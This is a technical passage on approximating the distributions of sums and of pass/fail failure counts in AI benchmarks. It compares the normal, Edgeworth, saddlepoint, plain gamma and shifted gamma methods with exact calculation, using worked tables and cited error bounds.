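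Draper and Guo argue that absolute error is the more useful standard in everyday statistics. The skewness correction is largest at the mean, so a cutoff in the tails needs a smaller sample for the same absolute accuracy. They calculate that a cutoff at 3.29 standard deviations needs a sample about 522 times smaller than a cutoff at the mean. Absolute error suits someone who wants a central probability of 99.9% to be right within 0.05 percentage points, but it doesn't help an evaluator who wants to know whether an outcome has a chance of one in ten thousand or one in a million. In the last row of the table, the normal curve's absolute error is less than 0.01 percentage points.

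In the other tail, the expansion can give negative probabilities. For the 500 items that each fail 3% of the time, the chance of three or fewer failures is 0.018%. The normal curve gives 0.13%, which is too high, but the skewness term subtracts 0.14%, leaving about −0.012%. Draper and Guo note that when skewness is the main departure from normality, negative probabilities occur only in the shorter tail. They start near z = −(6/γ)^(1/3), which is about 2.9 standard deviations below the mean in this example. The ends of a 95% range are well inside that limit.

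### Bounds on the error

An expansion estimates the normal curve's error, while a bound gives a limit that the error can't exceed. For n identically distributed variables, the Berry–Esseen bound is C × β/√n, where C is a constant and β is the average cubed distance from the mean divided by the cube of the standard deviation.

Esseen proved in 1956 that the constant C can't be lower than about 0.4097. After decades of reductions, the best value proved for all distributions and sample sizes is 0.4690. A proof by He and Cheng shows that 0.4097 works for every distribution once n exceeds a universal threshold, but that threshold is about twice e raised to the power 10¹⁷, so the result has no direct use for benchmarks. They also cite a theorem by Schulz, which shows that 0.4097 works at every sample size for variables with two possible values, such as scores on equally difficult pass/fail items.

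For 500 items that each fail 3% of the time, this bound can be compared with the actual errors:

| Approximation | Largest error in a cumulative probability |
|---|---|
| Berry–Esseen bound | 10.1 points |
| Normal curve | 6.8 points |
| Normal curve with half unit | 1.6 points |
| Half unit and skewness term | 0.15 points |

Most of the normal curve's error comes from the steps, and most of the rest comes from skewness. The bound isn't far above the uncorrected error, but it would take about 8,200 such items to bring the bound below 2.5 points, the nominal size of one tail.

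For items of unequal difficulty, the best constant that Derumigny and colleagues cite is 0.5583. For pass/fail items, this limits the error to 0.5583/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the total score. Bringing that limit below 2.5 percentage points requires a variance of about 500, and therefore at least 500 expected failures.

Derumigny and colleagues derived explicit bounds on the error that remains after the skewness correction, for both identically and non-identically distributed variables. They call a bound uninformative if it exceeds the test's significance level. For identically distributed variables with a kurtosis (a measure of tail weight) of at most 9, the existing Berry–Esseen bound is uninformative at the 1% level up to 59,389 observations. Their new bound lowers this limit only to 55,894. At the 5% level the new bound is worse, remaining uninformative up to 6,705 observations,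 compared with 2,375 for the existing bound.

The figures are much better for smooth distributions, but pass/fail items don't qualify. The expansion has no half-unit correction, so the steps in a count's distribution keep the error at order 1/√n. The kurtosis limit also excludes rare failures, because a pass/fail item satisfies it only if both outcomes have a probability of at least 9.2%.

Bounds that include the half unit are far tighter. Bobkov and Ulyanov describe a theorem by Deheuvels, Puri and Ralescu for pass/fail items with unequal probabilities. With both corrections, the error is at most a constant divided by σ², instead of by σ. Mikhailov later gave an explicit version, valid when σ is at least 10:

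error ≤ (σ + 3)/(4σ³).

At σ = 10 this is 0.33 percentage points, compared with 5.6 points from the Berry–Esseen bound for unequal items. An error of 0.33 points is tolerable in a 2.5% tail. But at a 3% failure rate, a standard deviation of 10 requires about 3,440 items, and the 500-item example has a standard deviation of only 3.8. The table shows that the corrections also work well in that example, although this theorem doesn't prove it.

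Some benchmarks award several points per item. Bobkov and Ulyanov extend the result to independent whole-number scores, with an error that depends on how evenly probability is spread across neighboring totals. Suppose every item earns 0 or 2 points, except for a 1-point score so rare that the whole benchmark is unlikely to contain one. Almost all totals are then even, and a smooth curve can't reproduce the alternation between likely even totals and unlikely odd ones. The alternation fades once the benchmark is long enough to produce several 1-point scores.

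Dolgopyat and Hafouta show that the standard expansion can fail for bounded whole-number variables because of this kind of imbalance. Their condition for the expansion holds for pass/fail items whenever the variance of the total keeps growing. For other scoring rules, an evaluator should check for common steps before using a smooth approximation.

### The saddlepoint method and exact calculation

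The normal curve is most accurate near the mean, so the saddlepoint method moves the mean to the cutoff. It multiplies every item's odds of failure by the same factor, e^θ, chosen to make the new expected count equal the cutoff. It then approximates the new distribution near its center and converts the result back to the original distribution. For the Poisson count with a mean of 4 and a cutoff of 10, the factor is 2.5.

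With K(θ) = log E[e^(θX)], where X is now the total count, the usual formula for a whole-number cutoff k above the mean is

P(X ≥ k) ≈ 1 − Φ(w) + φ(w)(1/u − 1/w),

where w = √(2[θk − K(θ)]) and u = (1 − e^(−θ))√K″(θ). In the example, θ = 0.916, w = 2.515 and u = 1.897. The result is 0.00813, which matches the exact probability to three significant figures. For 14 or more failures, where the Edgeworth figure was more than seven times too small, the saddlepoint figure is within 0.1% of the exact one.

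The method can still go wrong when the cutoff is on the other side of the mean. Peres, Lee and Keich (2020), in *Exactly computing the tail of the Poisson-Binomial Distribution*, tested a published implementation on 10,000 trials with success probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The expected count is about 5,000, so a count of at least 4,000 is almost certain. Yet for cutoffs below 4,000, the implementation returned probabilities under 0.1 and occasionally values above 1. Calculating the smaller tail and subtracting it from 1 avoids this problem.

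Exact calculation is often simpler. Start with no items, when the chance of zero failures is 1. Then add the items one at a time. When an item has failure probability q, the new chance of k failures is

(1 − q) × (old chance of k failures) + q × (old chance of k − 1 failures).

This procedure, called direct convolution, gives the whole Poisson-binomial distribution. For 500 items it takes about 125,000 such updates, which a laptop does in well under a second. The number of updates grows with the square of the number of items.

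Faster methods use the Fourier transform, but Peres and colleagues found that these methods can't recover probabilities below about 10⁻¹⁶. Fourier methods add positive and negative numbers that nearly cancel, so rounding errors can exceed a tiny result. Direct convolution avoids this cancellation because it adds only nonnegative numbers. *A Fast and Accurate Numerical Method for the Left Tail of Sums* (2024) uses error bounds to reach a similar conclusion, that direct convolution can have a much smaller relative error for very small tails.

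Peres and colleagues solve the problem by changing the odds, as in the saddlepoint method, before applying the Fourier transform. This makes the probabilities of interest large enough not to be lost in rounding. Their program, ShiftConvolve, is nearly as accurate as direct convolution and much faster when there are many items. Any of these exact methods is accurate enough for a tail of 2.5%.

The harder requirement is knowing each item's failure probability, which can't be estimated well enough from one answer per item. If an evaluator used the observed results as probabilities, every item would get a value of 0 or 1, and the "exact" distribution would put all its probability on the observed score. The binomial distribution avoids this problem for randomly drawn items with one answer each, because it depends only on the average failure rate.

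## When does a gamma distribution fit a sum better than a normal one?

A gamma distribution that starts at zero usually fits a sum better than a normal distribution with the same mean and variance if the sum's skewness exceeds its standard deviation divided by its mean. Sums of waiting times and insurance claims often meet this condition. A gamma with a free starting point can also match the skewness, so it usually fits a skewed sum much better than either of the other two. These results apply to sums of many independent quantities that vary smoothly, so they don't cover pass/fail items.

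### From a straight line to a gamma

Data on the times between earthquakes, the growth of microbes and the fracture of rocks all look gamma-distributed, and researchers in each field have proposed their own mechanisms. Castro and Cuesta (2026) argue in *Beyond the Central Limit* that adding positive quantities is enough to explain the pattern. They derive the normal and gamma distributions from two approximations to the same function.

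Let S be the sum, with mean μ, variance σ² and third cumulant κ₃, and let K(t) = log E[e^(tS)], the function whose coefficients are the cumulants. Its derivative is

K′(t) = μ + σ²t + κ₃t²/2 + …

This derivative is also the mean S would have if we multiplied the probability of each outcome x by e^(tx) and rescaled the probabilities to sum to 1, as in the saddlepoint method.

The central limit theorem amounts to approximating K′(t) by the straight line μ + σ²t. Integrating this line gives μt + σ²t²/2, the cumulant generating function of a normal distribution. But the line is negative for t below −μ/σ², while K′(t) is the mean under a reweighted distribution, which can't be negative for a positive quantity.

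Castro and Cuesta replace the line with a Padé approximant, a ratio of polynomials that matches a function's value and first few derivatives at one point. The simplest one that keeps the sum positive is

K′(t) ≈ μ/(1 − σ²t/μ).

It has the same value and slope as the line at t = 0, and it is positive over the range where it applies, t < μ/σ². Integrating gives −(μ²/σ²) log(1 − σ²t/μ), which is the K of a gamma distribution with shape α = μ²/σ² and density proportional to x^(α−1)e^(−αx/μ) for positive x. We call this distribution the plain gamma. It starts at zero, has the same mean and variance as the sum, and has skewness 2/√α, or 2σ/μ.

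The next approximant also matches the third cumulant:

K′(t) ≈ μ + σ²t/(1 − κ₃t/(2σ²)).

The result is the shifted gamma, which has shape 4/γ² and starts at μ − 2σ/γ for a sum with positive skewness γ. Higher approximants correspond to sums of several shifted gammas. Adding more terms to the straight line is riskier because the polynomial can imply negative probabilities.

Requiring positivity isn't enough to determine the gamma. The function μ/√(1 − 2σ²t/μ) is also positive and has the same value and slope at t = 0, but it gives the inverse Gaussian, a different skewed distribution. The case for the gamma therefore depends on how well it fits.

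### Measuring the fit

Castro and Cuesta measure fit with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a true density p and an approximation q, it is the average log ratio of the two, taken under the true distribution:

D = ∫ p(x) log[p(x)/q(x)] dx.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions is zero only when they are identical. A sum of 30 exponential waiting times with the same mean has a divergence of 0.0112 from the matching normal distribution. It would take about 90 such sums for the expected log-likelihood ratio in favor of the true gamma distribution to reach 1, or odds of about 2.7 to 1.

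If the approximation has the right mean and variance but skewness γ′ instead of γ, the leading term is

D ≈ (γ − γ′)²/12.

The 12 comes from the Edgeworth expansion. If p = q(1 + ε), where ε is small and averages to zero under q, expanding the logarithm shows that D is about half the average of ε². The one-term Edgeworth density is φ(z)[1 + γ(z³ − 3z)/6], so two distributions that differ only in skewness have ε ≈ (γ − γ′)(z³ − 3z)/6. Under the normal curve, (z³ − 3z)² averages 15 − 18 + 9 = 6, so D is about ½ × 6/36 = 1/12 of the squared skewness difference, (γ − γ′)².

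Once the skewness matches, the leading term of the divergence comes from the fourth cumulant. The divergence is then about (κ̄₄ − κ̄₄′)²/48, where κ̄₄ and κ̄₄′ are the two distributions' fourth cumulants divided by σ⁴. The factor 1/48 is ½ × 24/24², because the corresponding polynomial is (z⁴ − 6z² + 3)/24 and the average square of its numerator is 24. In *Rate of convergence and Edgeworth-type expansion in the entropic central limit theorem*, Bobkov, Chistyakov and Götze (2013) prove that, for normal approximations to sums of identically distributed variables, the factor is 1/(2 × k!) when the first mismatch is in the kth cumulant.

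For n similar terms, the divergence shrinks like 1/n for the normal and usually for the plain gamma, but like 1/n² for the shifted gamma. The formula is accurate even at moderate n. For a gamma with shape α, it gives a divergence from the matching normal of 1/(3α), or 0.0111 in the example with 30 waiting times. This power-law decay explains why the numerical plot in *Quantifying normal approximation accuracy* is a straight line on logarithmic axes.

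An approximation can have inaccurate tails even when the divergence is small, because the divergence is an average that gives little weight to rare outcomes. Pinsker's inequality limits the error in any event's probability to √(D/2), which is 7.5 percentage points for D = 0.0112. In that example, the sum has a 3.4% chance of being more than 1.96 standard deviations above its mean and a 1.4% chance of being that far below it. The normal curve gives 2.5% for each.

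### When the plain gamma wins

The normal has zero skewness and the plain gamma has skewness 2σ/μ. To leading order, the gamma therefore has the smaller divergence when the sum's skewness γ is closer to 2σ/μ than to zero, which means γ > σ/μ. For identically distributed terms, γ and σ/μ both shrink like 1/√n, so adding more terms doesn't change which approximation is better.

A sum can always be positive and still fail this condition. For example, a sum of numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has no skewness, so the normal fits it better. The gamma's fit also depends on where zero is. Adding 10 to every term raises the sum's mean without changing the shape of its distribution. The normal fits as well as before, but the plain gamma becomes more symmetric and can fit worse.

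Castro and Cuesta prove that the condition always holds for independent exponential variables, even with unequal rates. An exponential with rate λ has mean b = 1/λ, variance b² and third cumulant 2b³. The third cumulant of the sum is 2Σb³, while that of the plain gamma is 2σ⁴/μ = 2(Σb²)²/Σb. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

(Σb²)² ≤ Σb × Σb³,

so the plain gamma is never more skewed than the sum. Its skewness is also positive, which puts it closer to the truth than the normal's zero. The gamma keeps this advantage as n grows, although both approximations become more accurate.

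### Three tests

Castro and Cuesta first tested a sum of 30 exponentials, with rates drawn from a uniform distribution between 1 and 2, a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, a log-normal, or a power law. They also tried a sum with one rate ten times lower than the rest. The plain gamma had a smaller divergence than the normal in every case. The visible errors were in the extreme tails and occurred when some rates were near zero, when the rates spanned several orders of magnitude, or when one term was much slower than the others.

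The case with one slow term shows how large these errors can be. Suppose 29 terms have mean 1 and one has mean 10. The sum has a mean of 39, a standard deviation of 11.4 and a skewness of 1.40, but the plain gamma has a skewness of only 0.58. These are the chances of a sum far above the mean:

| Distribution | More than 1.96 standard deviations above | More than 4 standard deviations above |
|---|---|---|
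| Exact | 4.6% | 0.46% |
| Normal | 2.5% | 0.003% |
| Plain gamma | 3.8% | 0.09% |
| Shifted gamma | 4.9% | 0.41% |

At four standard deviations, the plain gamma's tail probability is more accurate than the normal's but still five times too low. Far into the right tail, the slow term determines the true probability, which falls by a factor of e every 10 units, whereas the plain gamma's tail falls by roughly that factor every 3.3 units.

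According to Castro and Cuesta's formula for this case, the gamma distribution fits worst when one term is about 18 times slower than the rest. If that term is even slower, the fit improves again, because the term dominates the sum and a single exponential is a gamma distribution.

The shifted gamma fits the right tail well but fails on the left. It gives zero probability to values below 22.8, where the sum falls about 2% of the time, so the KL divergence is infinite. The formula with 1/48 does not account for this. The same problem occurs whenever the exponential rates are unequal, because the sum is then more skewed than the plain gamma and the shifted gamma starts above zero. With many comparable terms, the probability that the sum falls below that starting point is negligible.

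The second test was a sum of 15 truncated normals, which are normal variables restricted to positive values. Let m and s be the mean and standard deviation before truncation. Castro and Cuesta found that the normal approximation became better than the plain gamma once m exceeded about one s. The density printed in their paper lacks the usual factor of 2 in the exponent. With that factor restored, the condition γ > σ/μ puts the crossover at 0.9, close to the reported value. The leading-order formulas give these divergences:

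| m/s | Normal | Plain gamma | Shifted gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.0096 | 0.0008 | 0.00003 |
| 1 | 0.0019 | 0.0023 | 0.00003 |
| 2 | 0.0003 | 0.0027 | 0.00001 |

At m/s = 2, truncation removes only 2.3% of the original distribution, so the sum is nearly symmetric and the plain gamma is much too skewed. Castro and Cuesta report that the shifted gamma extends the useful range to about two standard deviations. The formulas give a more favorable result, in which the shifted gamma still fits much better than the normal at m/s = 2.

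The last test used six generalized gamma distributions, whose right tails fall faster than an exponential. Castro and Cuesta took the parameters from a model of species abundance in six ecological niches. A gamma distribution fitted a single niche poorly but the sum of all six well. Ecologists have treated gamma-shaped abundance data as a clue to how ecosystems work, but this test weakens that inference because totals can look gamma-distributed when their parts don't.

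### Earlier uses of the gamma

The approximations are much older. Insurers need the distribution of total claims, a sum of positive amounts, and the price of cover against extreme losses depends on that distribution's right tail. In *Expansion of Probability Density Functions as a Sum of Gamma Densities*, Bowers (1966) describes a plain gamma distribution that D. K. Bartlett had used for this purpose. D. A. Jones suggested moving its starting point to match the third moment.

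Bowers tested several methods on an example by the statistician Harald Cramér. The number of claims follows a Poisson distribution with mean 16, and each claim is exponential with mean 1. Here are Bowers's results, with the normal and shifted gamma added for comparison:

| Total claims | Exact | Normal | Edgeworth (four terms) | Plain gamma | Shifted gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | 0.34% | 1.70% | 0.26% | 0.11% | 0.41% |
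| Above 32 | 0.78% | 0.23% | 0.84% | 1.00% | 0.80% |
| Above 40 | 0.039% | 0.001% | −0.010% | 0.078% | 0.043% |

The plain gamma has a skewness of 0.71, while the actual total's is 0.53, so the gamma's right tail is too heavy and its left tail too light. The normal makes the opposite errors and is off by a larger factor in all three rows. The shifted gamma is close in all three and, unlike the Edgeworth expansion, can't produce a negative probability.

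*Approximations to Risk Theory's F(x,t) by Means of the Gamma Distribution* (Seal, 1977) compared a gamma distribution matched on three moments with the "normal power" method, which corrects a normal distribution for skewness. The gamma was more accurate for 27 of 38 probabilities, including 9 of the 12 at four or more standard deviations above the mean. But it did badly for one set of fire insurance claims with a skewness of about 3.8, giving a 26% chance that total claims would exceed their mean when the correct figure was 37%.

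Choirat and Seri, in *Comparison of Approximations for Compound Poisson Processes*, derived the errors of nine such methods for total claims. The skewness error disappears for the shifted gamma, leaving a main error in the cumulative probability of

φ(z)(z³ − 3z)(1.5γ² − κ̄₄)/24.

The last bracket is the fourth-cumulant mismatch that also determines the KL divergence, since a gamma with skewness γ has a standardized fourth cumulant of 1.5γ². The resulting error is zero at z = 1.73 and still small at z = 1.96, so the shifted gamma is especially accurate near the ends of a 95% range. An inverse Gaussian matched on three moments was about as accurate, which again suggests that matching the skewness matters more than choosing a gamma.

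Covo and Elalouf (2014), in *A novel single-gamma approximation to the sum of independent gamma variables*, already describe the plain gamma as the common approximation for sums of gamma or exponential variables with unequal rates. In physics, *Local Number Fluctuations in Hyperuniform and Nonhyperuniform Systems* (2020) shows that a gamma fits the number of points in a large window for every model studied that obeys a central limit theorem. Castro and Cuesta's main contribution is to explain why the gamma appears so often.

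Hall (1983), in *Chi Squared Approximations to the Distribution of a Sum*, proposed approximations with a proven error of order 1/n, and a further adjustment that reduces the error to order 1/n^1.5. Chi-squared distributions are gammas, so shifting and rescaling one gives a shifted gamma.

Boutsikas (2015), in *Penultimate gamma approximation in the CLT for skewed distributions*, bounds the error of approximating a sum of n skewed terms. The error is measured by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It shrinks like 1/n for a suitable shifted gamma and like 1/√n for the normal. An unshifted gamma generally improves no faster than the normal, because its skewness doesn't fully match the sum's.

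Matching the skewness with another curve doesn't always achieve the 1/n rate. *Improved Approximation of the Sum of Random Vectors* (Christiansen and Loperfido, 2014) uses a skew-normal distribution, which is a normal curve with an extra parameter for asymmetry. For a sum of five exponentials, this reduces the largest error in a cumulative probability from 6.0 to 2.0 percentage points. But the guaranteed bound on the skew-normal's error shrinks only like n^(−2/3), because its fourth cumulant shrinks more slowly than the sum's. A gamma avoids this problem because its cumulants shrink at the same rates as those of a sum.

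### Conditions on the sum

The terms must be independent, and no small group of them should dominate the sum. They also need finite moments. Bobkov and colleagues require a finite fourth moment for the formula with 1/12, and if only the variance is finite, the divergence from the normal can shrink arbitrarily slowly. For a shifted gamma, the sum must also have nonzero skewness. If the skewness is negative, the curve has to be reversed so that its long tail points left. For the plain gamma, the sum must have zero as its natural starting point and a skewness greater than σ/μ.

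The comparisons also assume that the analyst knows the exact mean and variance and, for the shifted gamma, the third cumulant. Estimating them from the same data adds errors that these formulas leave out.

The distribution must also be smooth enough. Bobkov and colleagues require the sum to have a density, and Boutsikas requires terms with at least a partly continuous distribution. The distribution of a pass/fail total rises in steps, so these theorems don't cover it. Christiansen and Loperfido use coin flips to show that the steps keep the normal curve's error from shrinking faster than 1/√n. A continuous curve with the correct skewness has the same limit unless it is also corrected for the steps.

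## Does the gamma advantage hold for pass/fail items?

The gamma advantage mostly doesn't hold for pass/fail items. If every item is equally likely to fail, the plain gamma never fits the failure count better than the normal, judging by the leading term of the KL divergence, though the two fit nearly equally well when failures are rare. If items differ in how likely they are to fail, the plain gamma can fit better, but only when some items fail almost every time and others almost never do. The shifted gamma fits much better because it also matches the skewness.

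Castro and Cuesta derived their formulas for continuous quantities and did not apply them to pass/fail items. The derivation here applies them to such items by substituting the cumulants of a pass/fail total.

### Comparing a count with a smooth curve

The KL divergence of a count from any continuous distribution is infinite. A count has a positive probability of being exactly 15, for example, while a continuous distribution gives any single number probability zero, so the log ratio is infinite. Gavalakis and Kontoyiannis (2021), in *Entropy and the discrete central limit theorem*, avoid this by binning the normal curve, giving each whole number the area under the curve between that number and the next. They prove that for independent items with the same distribution, the divergence from the binned normal shrinks to zero as the number of items grows.

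Those bins work for a limit theorem but are a poor choice for a finite benchmark. Using a bin from 15 to 16 for a count of 15, instead of 14.5 to 15.5, shifts the whole approximation down by half a unit. This shift adds about 1/(8σ²) to the divergence, where σ is the standard deviation of the count. When failures are rare, that is more than the roughly 1/(12σ²) added by the normal's lack of skewness.

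Centering each bin on its whole number is the same half-unit correction as before, and it removes the larger error. As in the continuous case, the leading term of the divergence is then (γ − γ′)²/12, where γ is the skewness of the count and γ′ is the skewness of the approximation. The comparisons below all use centered bins.

### Equally difficult items

Suppose n items each fail with probability q. The failure count has mean μ = nq, variance σ² = μ(1 − q) and third cumulant σ²(1 − 2q). Its skewness is therefore (1 − 2q)/σ. The plain gamma has skewness 2σ/μ, which equals 2(1 − q)/σ. The difference is

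(1 − 2q)/σ − 2(1 − q)/σ = −1/σ,

whatever the failure rate. The leading terms of the two divergences are

- normal: (1 − 2q)²/(12σ²)
- plain gamma: 1/(12σ²)

The gamma advantage does not hold for pass/fail items if we measure error by the squared difference in skewness between the approximation and the true distribution, divided by 12. For n independent items that each fail with probability q, and approximations with the correct mean and variance, this error is (1 − 2q)²/(12nq(1 − q)) for the normal and 1/(12nq(1 − q)) for the gamma. Since (1 − 2q)² is below 1 for any q strictly between 0 and 1, the normal always has the smaller error by this measure. With 500 items, the normal and gamma errors are 0.0012 and 0.0019 at a 10% failure rate, and 0.0051 and 0.0057 at a 3% failure rate.

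As failures become rarer, the count approaches a Poisson distribution, whose skewness is one over the square root of its mean. The plain gamma has twice that skewness and the normal has none, so the truth is halfway between them. The tails show this clearly. Here are the chances for 500 items that each fail 3% of the time:

| Failures | Exact | Normal | Plain gamma | Shifted gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
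| 7 or fewer | 1.68% | 2.46% | 0.93% | 1.74% |
| 23 or more | 3.06% | 2.46% | 3.66% | 3.10% |

In the right tail, the normal is 0.6 points too low and the plain gamma 0.6 points too high.

Fitting the plain gamma to passes instead of failures gives the same leading term. For a model that scores 97% on 500 items, the pass count has a skewness of −0.25 and the fitted gamma has a skewness of +0.02. This gamma is skewed slightly in the wrong direction, whereas the gamma fitted to failures is skewed in the correct direction but too strongly.

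These results also apply to items of unequal difficulty if the evaluator draws them at random and the model answers each one once. The failure count is then exactly binomial, so the plain gamma interval performs worse in this case too.

### A fixed list of unequal items

For a fixed list, the plain gamma beats the normal when γ > σ/μ. Multiplying out gives a condition on the cumulants:

μκ₃ > σ⁴.

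It becomes easier to read if each item counts in proportion to its failure probability. In other words, pick one of the model's failures at random and ask how likely that item was to fail. Let m be the mean of this weighted distribution of failure probabilities, and v its variance. Then Σq² = μm and Σq³ = μ(v + m²), so

σ² = μ(1 − m) and κ₃ = μ(1 − 3m + 2v + 2m²).

Putting these into the condition and canceling μ² leaves

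1 − 3m + 2v + 2m² > 1 − 2m + m²,

or

v > m(1 − m)/2.

A quantity between 0 and 1 with mean m has a variance of at most m(1 − m), which it reaches only if it is always 0 or 1. The plain gamma therefore does better than the normal only if v is more than half of this maximum. If all the failures come from items of similar difficulty, v is close to zero and the normal does much better.

### Why beta-distributed difficulties don't help

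Researchers often describe the spread of item difficulties with a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1. One use is predicting pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at an item succeeds. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) models the pass probabilities of benchmark problems this way and shows that, under this model, the negative logarithm of the average pass@k falls as a power of k when k is large. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) first predicts the average pass probability of questions, then uses a beta distribution for the remaining variation between them.

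No beta distribution of difficulties meets the condition for the plain gamma. If the failure probabilities have a beta distribution with parameters a and b, weighting them by q changes the parameters to a + 1 and b. The variance of the weighted distribution is

v = m(1 − m)/(a + b + 2).

Both parameters are positive, so the denominator is greater than 2 and v falls short of half the maximum. It gets close to half only when nearly every item either always passes or always fails. (A short list of items drawn from a beta distribution can satisfy the condition by chance, since its own spread may differ from that of the distribution.)

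Wang's proposal, a beta distribution whose parameters sum to 1, gives a third of the maximum. For 500 items and 97% accuracy, the leading term is then 0.0011 for the normal and 0.0049 for the plain gamma.

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a variant, the scaled beta distribution, which runs from 0 to a maximum that may be below 1. If pass probabilities follow it, the plain gamma interval still can't outperform the normal interval for the number of passes, but it can for the number of failures. When the maximum is below 1, even the easiest items have a small chance of failing, while other items may fail nearly every time, and together these can produce enough spread.

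Repeated answers can also reverse the result when the items are a random sample. For Wang's distribution at 97% accuracy, the normal has the smaller leading term with one answer per item. With two answers, the plain gamma's leading term is 26% smaller than the normal's, and with ten it is 61% smaller. An item's failures over many attempts behave more like the positive continuous quantities for which Castro and Cuesta developed the gamma approximation.

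### Failures that are certain

The plain gamma can fit a pass/fail total almost perfectly by coincidence. Suppose 1,000 items each fail 1% of the time and another 10 always fail. The number of failures has a mean of 20, a variance of 9.9 and a third cumulant of 9.70, so its skewness is 0.311. The plain gamma with the same mean and variance has a skewness of 0.315.

Now add 90 more items that always fail. They add no uncertainty, but they raise the mean, which makes the plain gamma more symmetric. The table gives its estimate of the chance that at least 20 of the 1,000 uncertain items fail:

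| Items that always fail | Skewness of the count | Skewness of the plain gamma | Plain gamma's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.65% |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.36% |
| 100 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.16% |

The exact chance is 0.33% in every row, and the normal estimate is 0.13%. A single certain failure is enough to give the plain gamma the smaller leading term. With 100 certain failures, the plain gamma still beats the normal, by 0.0054 to 0.0081, but only because the two curves are becoming alike.

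Some items do seem to be almost certain failures. *KWBench* (2026) tests whether models notice problems in knowledge work without being told to look for them. The top eight models all failed the same 110 of its 223 tasks. They may have had some chance of passing these tasks, but many were probably close to certain failures. Dropping those would hardly change the uncertainty in a model's failure count, but it could change the plain gamma's fit a lot.

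The simplest remedy is to take out the certain failures and approximate the rest. Tang and Tang describe Röllin's translated Poisson distribution, a method that does this automatically. It shifts a Poisson distribution by a whole number to match the mean exactly and the variance to within one. For the example with 100 certain failures, the shift is exactly 100 and the remaining Poisson distribution has a mean of 10. The method's estimate is 0.35%, close to the exact 0.33%.

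A translated Poisson distribution also takes only whole-number values, so it needs no half-unit correction. For equally difficult items, its leading error term is smaller than the normal's whenever the failure rate is below 25%. However, the theoretical guarantee is weak, because Tang and Tang's error bound allows probabilities in this example to be off by about 20 percentage points.

### The shifted gamma

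Letting the gamma start somewhere other than zero solves the same problem and matches the skewness as well. For a count with positive skewness γ, the shape is 4/γ² and the start is μ − 2σ/γ, as for continuous sums, and the scale is σγ/2. For n equally difficult items with a failure rate below 50%, these become

- shape: 4nq(1 − q)/(1 − 2q)²
- scale: (1 − 2q)/2
- start: −nq/(1 − 2q)

For the example with 500 items and a 3% failure rate, the shifted gamma has a shape of 65.9, a scale of 0.47 and a start of −16.0. Adding an item that is certain to fail raises the start by one and doesn't change the shape or scale, so these items no longer affect how well the gamma fits. Certain failures also explain the earlier coincidence. The shifted gamma for the 1,000 uncertain items alone starts at −10.2. Adding the ten certain failures moves the start to −0.2, so the result is almost a plain gamma, which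 starts at 0.

The formulas allow a negative start, even though a count can't be negative. *Gamma Processes and Finite Time Survival Probabilities* (Dickson and Waters, 1993) lets the shift take either sign when approximating an insurer's total claims. If every claim has size 1, the total is a Poisson count with mean λ, and the paper's formulas give a gamma curve with shape 4λ, scale 1/2 and start −λ. This curve puts a little probability below zero, and with centered bins the natural choice is to add it to the probability of no failures.

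When the score is high, the pass count has negative skewness and the formulas don't work directly. The evaluator can instead apply them to the failure count and subtract the result from the number of items. If the skewness is very close to zero, the shape parameter is very large and the curve is nearly normal, so the normal approximation is adequate.

Furman, Kuznetsov and Miles (2021), in *Risk Aggregation*, say that the shifted gamma is very popular among practicing actuaries but call the choice of how many moments to match "somewhat ad hoc". A chapter of an actuarial textbook, *The individual risk model*, illustrates the shifted gamma with the problem of finding the chance of at least four deaths among a thousand young men who each have a 0.1% chance of dying within a year. A test for rare harmful outputs has the same mathematics.

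| Method | Chance |
|---|---|
| Exact binomial | 1.89% |
| Poisson | 1.90% |
| Normal | 0.62% |
| Shifted gamma | 2.12% |
| Normal power | 2.28% |

All three continuous methods use a cutoff of 3.5. With only one expected death, the shifted gamma estimate is 12% above the exact value, while the normal estimate is less than a third of it.

Matching a third moment doesn't improve every calculation. Dickson and Waters estimated the chance that an insurer stays solvent up to a given date. With gamma-distributed claims and initial reserves of four average claims, a gamma matched on two moments was off by up to 4%, while a shifted gamma, which also matches the third, was off by at most 0.3%. With the same reserves but heavier-tailed Pareto claims, the shifted gamma was off by up to 6%. With no initial reserves, it was much less accurate than the two-moment gamma.

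The shifted gamma also needs the third cumulant, and one answer per item isn't enough to estimate it when the list of items is fixed. According to *The individual risk model*, the errors of the shifted gamma and normal power methods are minor compared with the errors caused by imprecise estimates of the three moments.

### Equal divergence, opposite tails

The earlier test with 1,000 prompts and four expected harmful outputs shows that the KL divergence reveals little about a tail. The count is nearly Poisson with mean 4 and standard deviation 2. To leading order, the normal and the plain gamma both have a divergence of 1/48, or about 0.021, from it. We can compare their tails by calculating the probability each gives to 10 or more harmful outputs.

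The plain gamma has shape 4 and scale 1. Its area beyond 9.5 is

e^(−9.5) × (1 + 9.5 + 9.5²/2 + 9.5³/6) = 0.0149.

The shifted gamma has shape 16, scale 1/2 and start −4. The cutoff of 9.5 is 13.5 above the start, which is 27 times the scale. The chance that a gamma variable with shape 16 and scale 1 exceeds 27 equals the chance that a Poisson count with mean 27 is at most 15, which is 0.0088.

| Harmful outputs | Exact | Normal | Plain gamma | Shifted gamma |
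|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 4.0% | 0.18% | 2.2% |
| 10 or more | 0.81% | 0.30% | 1.49% | 0.88% |
| 14 or more | 0.0076% | 0.0001% | 0.071% | 0.012% |

The normal underestimates the chance of 10 or more harmful outputs, while the plain gamma gives nearly twice the true chance. Someone worried about underestimating bad runs might therefore prefer the gamma, although it also underestimates the chance of a run with no harmful outputs by a factor of ten. These errors don't show up in the divergences, which are tied.

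The tie is only approximate at such a small count. With centered bins, the full divergence is 0.036 for the plain gamma and 0.026 for the normal, or 0.019 for the normal if the area below −0.5 counts toward the outcome of no harmful outputs. Most of the gamma's disadvantage comes from that outcome.

For a divergence of 0.021, Pinsker's inequality allows an error of up to 10 percentage points in the probability of any event, which is too loose to be useful for an event whose probability is 0.81%. Guaranteeing an error below half a point would require a divergence under 0.00005. When failures are rare, the normal approximation needs about 1,700 expected failures to reach that divergence.

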